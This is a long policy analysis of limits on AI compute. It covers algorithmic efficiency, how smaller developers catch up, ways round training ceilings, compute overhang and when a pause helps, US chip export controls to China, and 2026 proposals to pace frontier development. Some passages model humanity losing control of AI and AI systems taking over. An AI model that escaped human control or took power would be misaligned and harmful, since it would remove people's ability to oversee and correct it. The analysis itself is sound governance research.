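Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. With a training run of 10¹⁵ operations, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same result. At 3 × 10¹⁶ operations it needed 26 times less, and if the trend continues, it would need more than 20,000 times less at 10²³. This one invention therefore saved more compute as developers used it in larger runs. The move to the transformer and a better balance between model size and data together explain most of the gain the experiments measured, so the apparently steady progress in algorithms may largely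 have come from applying these two discoveries with many more chips.

A limit on compute would then hold capabilities down for longer than the table suggests. But the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations, so the figure for 10²³ extrapolates the trend by five orders of magnitude.

Developers may also need large runs to find out which ideas work. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, University of Chicago researchers reviewed past advances and ran some small tests. They found that developers needed large amounts of compute to develop and confirm the most important improvements. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

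However, capabilities recently improved in a year when training compute grew little. Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely explanation, and a limit on compute might do little to stop that kind of progress.

Nobody has measured how much a ceiling would slow efficiency gains. If it halved the rate on a logarithmic scale, a gain of 3 times a year would become 1.7 times, and a capped run would take 4.2 years to match what a run ten times larger could do at the start. A gain of 16 times a year would become 4 times, and the capped run would catch up in 20 months. The slowdown would also depend heavily on what the rule covers. A ceiling on single runs leaves a developer free to use its other chips for thousands of smaller experiments, while a cap on capability research would limit those too.

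### Who catches up and who stays ahead

Greater efficiency helps everyone who owns chips. Suppose one developer can afford a training run of 10²⁴ operations and another can afford 10²⁶. If efficiency triples each year, the smaller developer can match the larger one's original run after about 4.2 years. By then the larger developer's effective compute has also grown 100-fold, without it buying more chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown use "access effect" for the growth in the number of actors who can reach a given level of capability, and "performance effect" for the growth in what each actor can do with its own compute.

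The performance effect matters more for power over rivals. A ceiling on the size of training runs that applied to everyone would prevent the richest developer from using its extra chips for a larger run, while smaller developers could still catch up to the ceiling.

A hundredfold advantage in compute might also matter less as everyone improves. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, worked out when this happens. They compared a frontier developer whose spending grows exponentially with a "meek" developer on a fixed budget. Both benefit from the same improvements in chips and algorithms, so their effective compute grows by factors of *b* and *a* a year, with *b* larger than *a*. If *P* is performance as a function of effective compute and both start at *C*₀, the gap after *t* years is

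*P*(*b*^*t* *C*₀) − *P*(*a*^*t* *C*₀).

If performance has an upper limit, the performance gap between the two developers eventually shrinks to nothing because both approach that limit. If performance grows with the logarithm of compute, the gap widens forever. The threshold between a shrinking and a widening gap is growth with the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. At that rate, the gap settles at a constant size.

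The same skill can fall on either side of that line, depending on how one measures it. Chess programs can keep getting stronger, but one running on a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so extra compute no longer helps anyone who only wants to beat humans. A coding model's success rate on one-hour tasks can't exceed 100 per cent, but the length of the tasks it can complete has no obvious limit. Most benchmarks run from 0 to 100 per cent, so scores will tend to converge whatever happens to the underlying abilities. A report that followers are catching up may reflect little more than the ceiling on scores.

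The measure of capability that matters for concentration of power probably varies from case to case. A government that wants to recognise faces and read its citizens' messages needs systems that are good enough for those tasks, and a limit on its compute would only delay its getting them. Fogelson and colleagues likewise conclude that export controls delay a restricted country's bounded capabilities but do not hold them down permanently. In a contest between an attacker and a defender, however, being slightly better may decide the outcome. Their framework does not model such contests, but they note that a frontier developer could keep winning them after the scores had almost converged. Even on bounded measures, the convergence is a long-run result. Gaps usually widen before they close, and a leader that keeps its algorithms secret can delay the closing.

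### Ways round a ceiling on training

A limit on training does not restrict models that already exist. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) therefore treats limits on training, post-training and inference as three separate tasks, each with its own tools.

More inference compute can make up for some missing training. A developer can let a model work on a problem for longer, or have it try many times and keep the best answer. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics tests. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that the returns fall sharply when the goal is to complete longer tasks. But a developer can also use inference compute to run more copies. A ruler who wants to replace officials needs many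 adequate systems, and a ceiling on the next training run would not limit how many copies of an existing model can run. If those copies did AI research, inference compute would also help improve capabilities.

Another route is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance and took about 3 per cent of its training compute. The usual way of counting FLOP includes only the small model's training. A law could count the large model's training too, but developers often do not disclose whether they have used distillation. Someone must first train the larger model, so distillation helps a capped developer to copy what uncapped developers have done but is much less useful for going beyond them.

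A developer could also spread one training run over several sites linked by a network. This would still break the law, because the total number of operations stays the same, but inspectors would see several modest data centres instead of one enormous one. The MIRI Technical Governance Team has examined whether such covert runs could undermine an international pause.

Barnett and colleagues warn that unmonitored compute becomes a risk if algorithms keep improving. The possible remedies they list include banning certain lines of research, tracking key researchers and, if compute requirements fall far enough, monitoring consumer computers. They acknowledge that such measures would greatly expand government authority over AI. Some people who want limits to prevent a concentration of power would find that hard to accept.

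### What builds up while a limit lasts

Chip factories can keep making chips while a limit on training is in force. The unused or redirected compute that builds up during the limit is called compute overhang, and it allows faster progress once the limit ends.

Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, shows how large it could become in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The paper models one frontier developer from when its AI can fully automate software engineering to when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Without limits, this takes 18 months in the model. Compute doubles every six months, half of it goes to capability research, and the research speeds up as better models do it faster.

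Suppose the developer waits a year before it starts. By then its compute has quadrupled, so research that would have taken half of its compute now takes an eighth. It can repeat each step of the original path exactly a year late and use the other seven eighths for something else.

The developer doesn't have to be so patient. If it goes back to using half of its chips, it has four times as much research compute as it would have had at that stage without the limit. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. On that assumption, the developer reaches the end of the path 5.2 months late instead of a year late.

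A cap that stays in place avoids the rush at the end, but it has to be severe. In Gan's model, extending the timeline from 18 months to 30 requires cutting capability research from 50 per cent of compute to 7.7 per cent for the whole period.

These results depend on compute growing at the same rate regardless of the rule. Investors might pay for fewer chips if developers could not use them for better models, or for more if they expected the limit to end soon. A limit on chip production would slow the growth of compute directly. Barnett and colleagues, whose plans include a moratorium on new AI chips, cite forecasts that the world's AI compute will grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. Even with no new chips, researchers could accumulate ideas for a large training run that was not yet allowed.

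An overhang could make concentration worse after the limit ends, because capabilities would then advance so quickly that a lag of a few months would mean a much larger gap in capability than before. The developer using the most chips to serve customers would also have the most to switch to research. Lifting the limit gradually, for example by raising the share of compute allowed for research in small steps, would reduce this danger.

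### When would a pause help most?

Gan's model also bears on timing, although the catastrophe in it is humanity irreversibly losing control of AI, not a few people gaining control over everyone else. It separates two sources of danger. State hazard comes from having an AI system of a given capability in use, and it accumulates every month. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability advances. During a pause, state hazard keeps accumulating but no step hazard is added.

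In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 70, even though nobody learns anything about safety during it. The developer spends the year with a fairly harmless model, then passes through the dangerous levels faster because its compute has kept growing. The later a pause begins, the more dangerous the model that remains in use, so pauses that start after month 12.8 raise the risk instead of lowering it.

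This result assumes that the pause lasts 12 months, safety research achieves nothing, compute keeps growing, and danger ends when the 18 months of development are complete. Most importantly, it assumes that the monthly hazard from development steps rises only in proportion to their speed, so taking the same steps faster is no more dangerous overall. Gan accepts that rapid catch-up could add risk if that last assumption is wrong. It probably is wrong for concentration of power, because courts, legislatures and rival states need time to respond to each step, so the figure of 12.8 months should not be read as a deadline for preventing a takeover.

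If safety research works, the case for an early pause gets stronger, because the findings make every later model safer. Gan tests this with a pause after which development resumes at its old pace, so the overhang has no effect. A short pause then stops being worthwhile between month 14.8 and month 16.7, depending on how much compute goes to safety during the pause.

A regulator might want to promise both to keep monthly risk under a ceiling and to limit delay so that a rival doesn't take the lead. Gan's scenario allows 12 months of delay because the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Without protection, the final model's monthly hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve it nearly six times. That would take at least 17.2 of the 30 months available, even with all compute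 devoted to safety research. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, the regulator can't keep both promises under any policy.

Gan's workable plan is to spend a year on safety and then repeat the original path with an eighth of the compute. The plan works only if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed, and at 69 per cent the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent. Customers would receive nothing until month 30. The inputs are either the AI Futures Project's judgments or Gan's illustrative values, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

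In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which Gan discusses, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a pause late in development may be worth more than one of the same length at the beginning, because stronger models can make safety research more productive. Extra time allows more of that research but also prolongs exposure to existing models. Bostrom also lists compute overhang as one way a pause can backfire.

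Gan tested this idea and found a modest effect. Tripling the productivity of safety research over the period did not change the best date to start a pause. The date moved to month 9.2 only when half of what researchers had learned from weak models also became useless for strong ones. Waiting until then left a 27 per cent risk of catastrophe, compared with 30 per cent for an immediate pause.

The risk that the developer would disobey could easily outweigh such a small benefit. Gan's model assumes that the developer follows the rule whenever it applies. But by month nine of the scenario, the developer's AI has been automating software engineering for most of a year. If its owner were the government, or a company the government had come to depend on, a pause that was easy to order at the start might by then be impossible to enforce.

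## What have the limits on chip exports to China done?

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to limit China's AI compute by controlling exports of AI chips. Buyers have looked for ways around the rules, and the US government has kept changing them. These controls are the largest real restraint on compute so far, but they restrict China and not the United States, and many of their supporters want to win the AI race rather than slow it down. When six senators introduced a bill to tighten the controls in December 2025, Chris Coons of Delaware said it would ensure the next generation of models was "built at home by American companies", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025).

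### Four years of changing rules

The 2022 rule restricted chips based on how fast they calculate and how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, reduced the data-exchange speed, left the calculation speed almost unchanged, and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before the Commerce Department restricted these chips too in October 2023. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used H800s for its V3 and R1 models.

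The 2023 rule set much stricter limits on chips' computing power, so Nvidia designed the H20 to comply. It had about 15 per cent of the H200's computing power, but it could move data in and out of memory quickly, which made it good for running AI models to answer users' requests. Chinese customers had bought about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), it was the first rule to control exports of the weights (the numbers that training produces) of the most advanced closed models. Companies never had to comply, because the Commerce Department under Donald Trump announced in May that it would withdraw the framework before the compliance date (*Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 2026).

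The Trump administration also changed its mind about individual chips. It began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said that resuming sales was necessary to restart shipments of critical materials from China, which had cut off rare-earth minerals and magnets. In August Trump said that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from high-end chip sales to China. Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the H20, ostensibly to promote domestic chips, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

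On 8 December 2025 the administration announced that it would allow sales of the far more powerful H200. This time the government would take 25 per cent, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). McGuire opposed the decision in *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

By late 2026 policy was tightening again. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, explains. Nvidia said that it had stopped selling H200s to China. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which still needed a final vote, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*:

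- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would have American officials negotiate with allies over the chipmaking tools their companies sell to China, and then impose controls on those companies directly.

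### How much compute China has anyway

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's peak arithmetic speed by that of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk added up every source of compute available to Chinese companies.

| Source | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
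| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14 per cent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold. A colleague estimated nearly the same number from the compute that Chinese models need for training and use.

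Most of the lower estimates of China's share are incomplete. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen, but it excluded smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate that about 10 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to China and 72 per cent to the United States. ChinaTalk took several inputs from Epoch AI, so the estimates support one another less than they might seem to.

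By ChinaTalk's count, a little over half of Chinese companies' compute came from smuggled or rented chips.

Estimates of chip smuggling involve a fair amount of guesswork. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in court cases and press investigations, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected shipments. It puts the share of diverted chips that are detected at between 10 and 80 per cent, and estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

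Renting chips was generally legal until the November 2026 rule, and its scale is even less certain because cloud companies don't publish the figures. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Chinese companies have used data centres in Southeast Asia to train models. ChinaTalk doubts that they can use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays, but this is unconvincing because a whole run can take place inside one foreign data centre.

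*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) attributes such leaks to the design of the controls. The controls depend on officials being able to tell who is using a chip after its sale, notice when a dealer sends it on through a third country, and prevent remote access, but they provide no means of doing any of this.

### What happened to Chinese chipmaking

The limits on chipmaking machines and memory seem to have held better than those on finished chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million, and its chips are so much faster that Huawei's will provide less than 4 per cent as much total computing power. The best Huawei chip has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

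High-bandwidth memory is the tightest constraint. Chinese factories can supply enough of it for only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips. Another 510,000 or so depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and the remaining 750,000 use a slower kind. If Huawei had to rely entirely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

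Chinese memory production is growing fast, however. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. The weaker performance of Huawei's chips then becomes the main obstacle. SMIC, which makes those chips, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines and fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese replacements for those machines until after 2030.

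### How far behind are Chinese models?

The chip gap is much larger than the gap between models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months up to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Neither CAISI nor DeepSeek is a neutral judge, but their estimates differ by only about two to five months.

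Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found a difference of only 2.7 per cent between the scores of the best American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global (2026). Given the convergence of scores that Fogelson and colleagues describe, a gap this small could still represent many months of work.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes a different problem with measuring the gap in months. Developers release models at irregular intervals, and a new model rarely scores exactly the same as an older rival. Analysts have to choose whether to compare it with the rival that scored just above it, the one that scored just below it, or a line drawn through all of them.

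Estimates of China's lag based on Epoch AI's data can vary widely. A version of Qwen3 that Alibaba released in July 2025 scored 145.3, slightly below the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3, released in April. Measured from o3's release, Qwen3's lag was a little over three months. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December, scored 144.6, also below o3, so its lag was nearly eight months. But each score is uncertain by several points and the models' ranges overlap, so the difference between these lags is not good evidence of a trend.

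More recent evidence is mixed. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, and Chinese developers have made many of the strongest open models. But CFR suggests that the American lead may be growing, because American companies are using AI to develop their next models faster.

### What the controls can and cannot explain

Nobody can observe what would have happened if China had been able to buy chips freely after 2022, so the effect of the controls can't be measured by comparison. Some effects are still fairly clear. Without the rules, Nvidia would have had no reason to make the H800 or H20, and nobody would have needed to smuggle chips that they could order openly. The controls also restrict specific machines and parts that Huawei lacks, which is stronger evidence of their effect than timing alone.

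The controls' effect on China's share of world compute is much harder to estimate, partly because American companies were spending enormous sums on compute during the same years. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle raised their combined share of the world's AI compute from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would probably have bought fewer chips than their American competitors even without the controls. China's own ban on the H20 chip then reduced purchases that the US had just permitted.

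The lag between Chinese and American models is even harder to attribute to the controls. American developers were already ahead in 2023, when Chinese companies could legally buy H800s, which were almost as good as the unrestricted version. SemiAnalysis does report that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. The controls probably added to the lag, but the available figures don't show whether they added one month or six.

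### Room for caution, or a faster race?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports the export controls and argues that a lead over China gives American developers room to be careful. At the end of November 2026, he proposed a legal speed limit on AI systems that build their successors. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026).

The lead is long enough for waits of that kind. If a developer waited 14 days six times a year while Chinese developers kept up their pace, it would lose 84 days a year, and a seven-month lead would last about two and a half years. A one-year pause would more than use up the lead.

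Developers may not use the lead in this way. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, but Parekh's account does not connect that decision to the lead over China. Export controls also do not protect a cautious American company from a less cautious American competitor. The seven-month lead is for the country as a whole, so a developer that waits may be overtaken by another American company long before a Chinese one catches up.

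Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told Trump and several senators in December 2025 that restricting his company's sales would only benefit Chinese firms such as Huawei. He has a commercial interest, but he is partly right. Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI compute, according to Epoch AI. By the end of 2025, Huawei was supplying more of China's new computing power than Nvidia was. Investors saw the opportunity too, and shares in Moore Threads, a Chinese chip designer, rose about 500 per cent when it went public in December 2025.

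But Huawei has not replaced the chips its new customers lost, because it still produces very little compute by American standards. IFP adds that Beijing can create demand for Huawei no matter what Washington allows Nvidia to sell. China's ban on the H20 supports this, although three years of controls may well have persuaded Beijing that it could not rely on American supplies. Huang's argument would be stronger for the 2030s if Chinese manufacturers overcame their problems with memory and lithography.

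*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a claim in a Brookings Institution article that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to write software that uses limited compute more efficiently. Chinese developers have used compute efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba trained the Qwen3 model mentioned above with 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fourteenth of its rough estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5. However, OpenAI used about the same amount as Alibaba to train gpt-oss-120b, which it gave away in August 2025. Companies with plenty of chips also want cheap models, so the controls may be only partly responsible for Chinese efficiency.

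The critics' best evidence that the limits have sped up the race is political. China cut off rare-earth supplies during the dispute, and the United States resumed H20 sales partly to get them back. Each government learned that the other could cut off something it needed. So far both have responded with economic measures, whereas Japan responded to the American oil embargo of 1941 by going to war.

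Together, the figures support what advocates of the controls say about hardware, at least until 2028. They are much weaker evidence that the United States can safely take a long pause while China continues.

### Whose power do the controls limit?

The controls reduce the danger that China will dominate AI, but they may increase the danger that the United States will, since it already has about seven times as much AI compute as China by Epoch AI's count. Other governments may see that advantage as a problem even if the US government trusts itself with it.

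Some of those governments are American allies and partners. The Match Act would override Dutch and Japanese decisions about what their own companies may sell, and the November 2026 rule affects data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The American government can also use the same legal powers to restrict finished models. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a letter it sent Anthropic in 2026, requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could receive the company's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. The foreign customers who lost access had no vote in the American government's decision.

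The effect among companies is less clear. Removing Chinese buyers leaves more chips for the five American companies that already own most of the world's supply. But the controls can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out. Chinese companies have released dozens of open models, a strategy DW links to the curbs on their access to advanced chips. These models give customers everywhere an alternative to American suppliers, as long as Chinese companies keep publishing them.

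Within the United States, the controls give the president wide discretion. The Trump administration blocked the H20, then allowed it in return for a share of the revenue, and later made a similar offer for the H200, all without a vote in Congress. The AI Overwatch Act, as introduced, would give Congress 30 days to block certain licences. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill and endorsed a post complaining that it would tie the president's hands. The bill would constrain the president less than that complaint implies, because Congress would have to pass a joint resolution, which the president could veto. Overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

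## Would a slowdown spread power or protect today's leaders?

The export controls slow China down but don't limit how fast American developers can go. In the second half of 2026, company heads, researchers and members of Congress proposed slowing the American developers too. Smaller companies objected that this would keep today's leaders ahead. A percentage limit, a fixed limit and a freeze affect competition quite differently, though both sides often talk about "a slowdown" as if there were only one kind.

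### What the 2026 proposals would do

Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he argued that an extra year or two for safety research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He asked frontier developers to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and he asked companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress. He also wanted the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

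Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November. He still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that the law would instead make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to work on its successors, except on their safety. An agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block models that pass a certain level of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute, but he doesn't suggest what the capability levels should be. The law would apply only to frontier developers.

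The developer could continue its research with older models during the wait. Suppose a new model would make research 20 per cent faster. Waiting 90 days to use it would set the developer back 15 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the same wait would set the developer back 45 days. The rule would therefore delay ordinary improvements very little, but sudden jumps a good deal more. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, still thinks the waits are too short and would let progress accelerate dramatically, according to Common Dreams.

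Besides adopting its own 14-day wait, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller experiments continue, which makes up for some of the lost time.

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, published their own proposal. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before going past each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman would set these thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts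 text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next in a text, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

A perplexity of 8 means that a model's prediction of the next word is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that developers calculate perplexity differently, which makes it hard to use as a common standard. Altman and Brockman also do not say what would happen to a company that ignored the limits.

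Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Read literally, the first criterion might cover models already on sale. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the threshold for the pause as 10²⁵ operations of training compute, which the department would adjust every year. During the pause, nobody could train or modify a system above that threshold, or release one that was not yet available.

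Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that once the pause ended, companies would have to submit their plans before developing a model and get approval before deploying it. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The House and Senate versions are in committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass when Sanders and Casar unveiled it in September.

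*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for measuring a slowdown. Larsen and Dean belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used. They want each company to record every job that runs on its chips and classify it as capability research or something else. The company would then publish the share of its compute that goes to each use, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In their example, a company cuts capability research from 66 to 20 per cent of its compute and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 per cent.

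Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a runaway burst of AI-driven research) by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent AI systems from taking over, so they would use the year to put stronger, more durable rules in place.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) instead suggests setting minimum shares of compute for uses other than capability research. For example, companies might have to spend at least 70 per cent on serving customers and 25 per cent on safety research, which would leave at most 5 per cent for capability research. They would have to publish nearly all of the safety work, so small developers could use it too. Another option in the paper would let companies use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training some months earlier,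 perhaps nine.

### Three developers under different rules

Suppose three developers own 100, 50 and 10 units of compute, and each uses 66 per cent of its compute for capability research. The table shows how much research compute each would have under different rules. The last column gives the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, calculated from research compute instead of sales. With three developers, the index cannot fall below 3,333.

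| Rule | Largest developer | Second | Third | Largest compared with third | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 66 | 33 | 6.6 | 10 times | 4,922 |
| 15% cap for everyone | 15 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 10 times | 4,922 |
| Cap of 10 units for everyone | 10 | 10 | 6.6 | 1.5 times | 3,442 |
| 15% cap on the largest only | 15 | 33 | 6.6 | 2.3 times | 4,554 |

A percentage cap on every developer cuts research by more than three quarters but leaves each one's share unchanged. The smallest developer still has a tenth of the leader's research compute, and it now needs longer to reach the leader's current level.

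A fixed cap makes the two largest developers equal and does not affect the third. It also gives a large company a reason to split up, because seven subsidiaries with up to 10 units of research each could do everything the original company did. To prevent this, a regulator would have to count companies with common owners as one, and perhaps also companies tied by investments and cloud contracts.

If the cap applies only to the largest developer, the second-largest takes the lead, with 60 per cent of all research. The index falls slightly, but research remains highly concentrated. Something similar happens when one company slows down voluntarily. Altman and Brockman say OpenAI's pause in September came at "a real competitive cost".

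This makes it hard to judge why the leaders want common rules. A company would ask for a rule that also bound its rivals whether it sincerely wanted to slow down or wanted to freeze its lead. Whether it supports a percentage cap or a fixed one might be better evidence of its motive.

Unlike a fixed cap, a percentage cap would also allow a company more research compute as it bought chips. Under a 15 per cent cap, the largest developer would need 440 units of compute to regain its 66 units for research. If its stock doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, it would reach 440 in about 13 months. A developer that couldn't afford more chips would stay at 1.5 units for research. Better algorithms would still weaken a fixed cap, however.

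A freeze on chip sales would preserve the present distribution of compute. Suppose the smallest developer has 10 units and would otherwise double its stock every year, while the largest has 100 and would add 50 per cent a year. After two years they would have 40 and 225 units, so the gap would shrink from tenfold to less than sixfold. A freeze would keep it at tenfold. But if the largest developer's stock were growing faster than everyone else's, a freeze would help the others. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that this is closer to recent history, since the largest American owners of AI compute have been increasing their share of the world's total. However, a freeze in 2022 would have kept out xAI, which did not yet exist.

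A cap on research frees chips for other uses. Under the 15 per cent rule, the largest developer gets 51 extra units to serve customers, which is more than its nearest rival owns in total. Customers would probably pay lower prices, but those prices might put a small company that depends on selling access to its models out of business.

### The cost of complying

Some compliance work is the same for a company of any size. Suppose that record-keeping, audits and lawyers cost each of the three developers as much as one unit of compute, and that each cuts its research compute under the 15 per cent cap by that amount. They then have 14, 6.5 and 0.5 units left. The leader's advantage over the second developer barely changes, but its advantage over the third rises from tenfold to 28-fold.

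Good evidence of such an effect comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and their outside suppliers of advertising, visitor statistics and other technology. One week after the law took effect, the websites' use of these suppliers for visitors from the EU had fallen by 15 per cent. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, and market concentration, as measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, rose by 17 per cent. Companies owned by Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase.

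Both changes had disappeared from the market as a whole by the end of 2018, though they persisted among advertising suppliers, the group that regulators watched most closely. The study compares the same market before and after the law, so its result for the first week is more reliable than its results for later months, when other things could also have changed.

The GDPR applied to small suppliers too, whereas Amodei would exempt smaller AI companies. The exemption would spare them the cost of audits but might not protect their sales. A hospital choosing between a model that a federal agency has tested and one that no agency has tested may well pick the first, just as websites kept the suppliers they thought safest under the GDPR. Common Dreams reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project fear Amodei's plan would let companies continue dangerous work "with a stamp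 of approval". That approval could also help those companies win customers.

Audits may also favour large companies, because the same percentage error would hide more compute at a larger company. Dean and Larsen concede on their proposal's website that companies under pressure could cheat their basic method, though they think extra checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of a company's compute, the largest developer in the example could hide 6 units of research, four times the smallest developer's whole legal allowance of 1.5.

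### The critics' case

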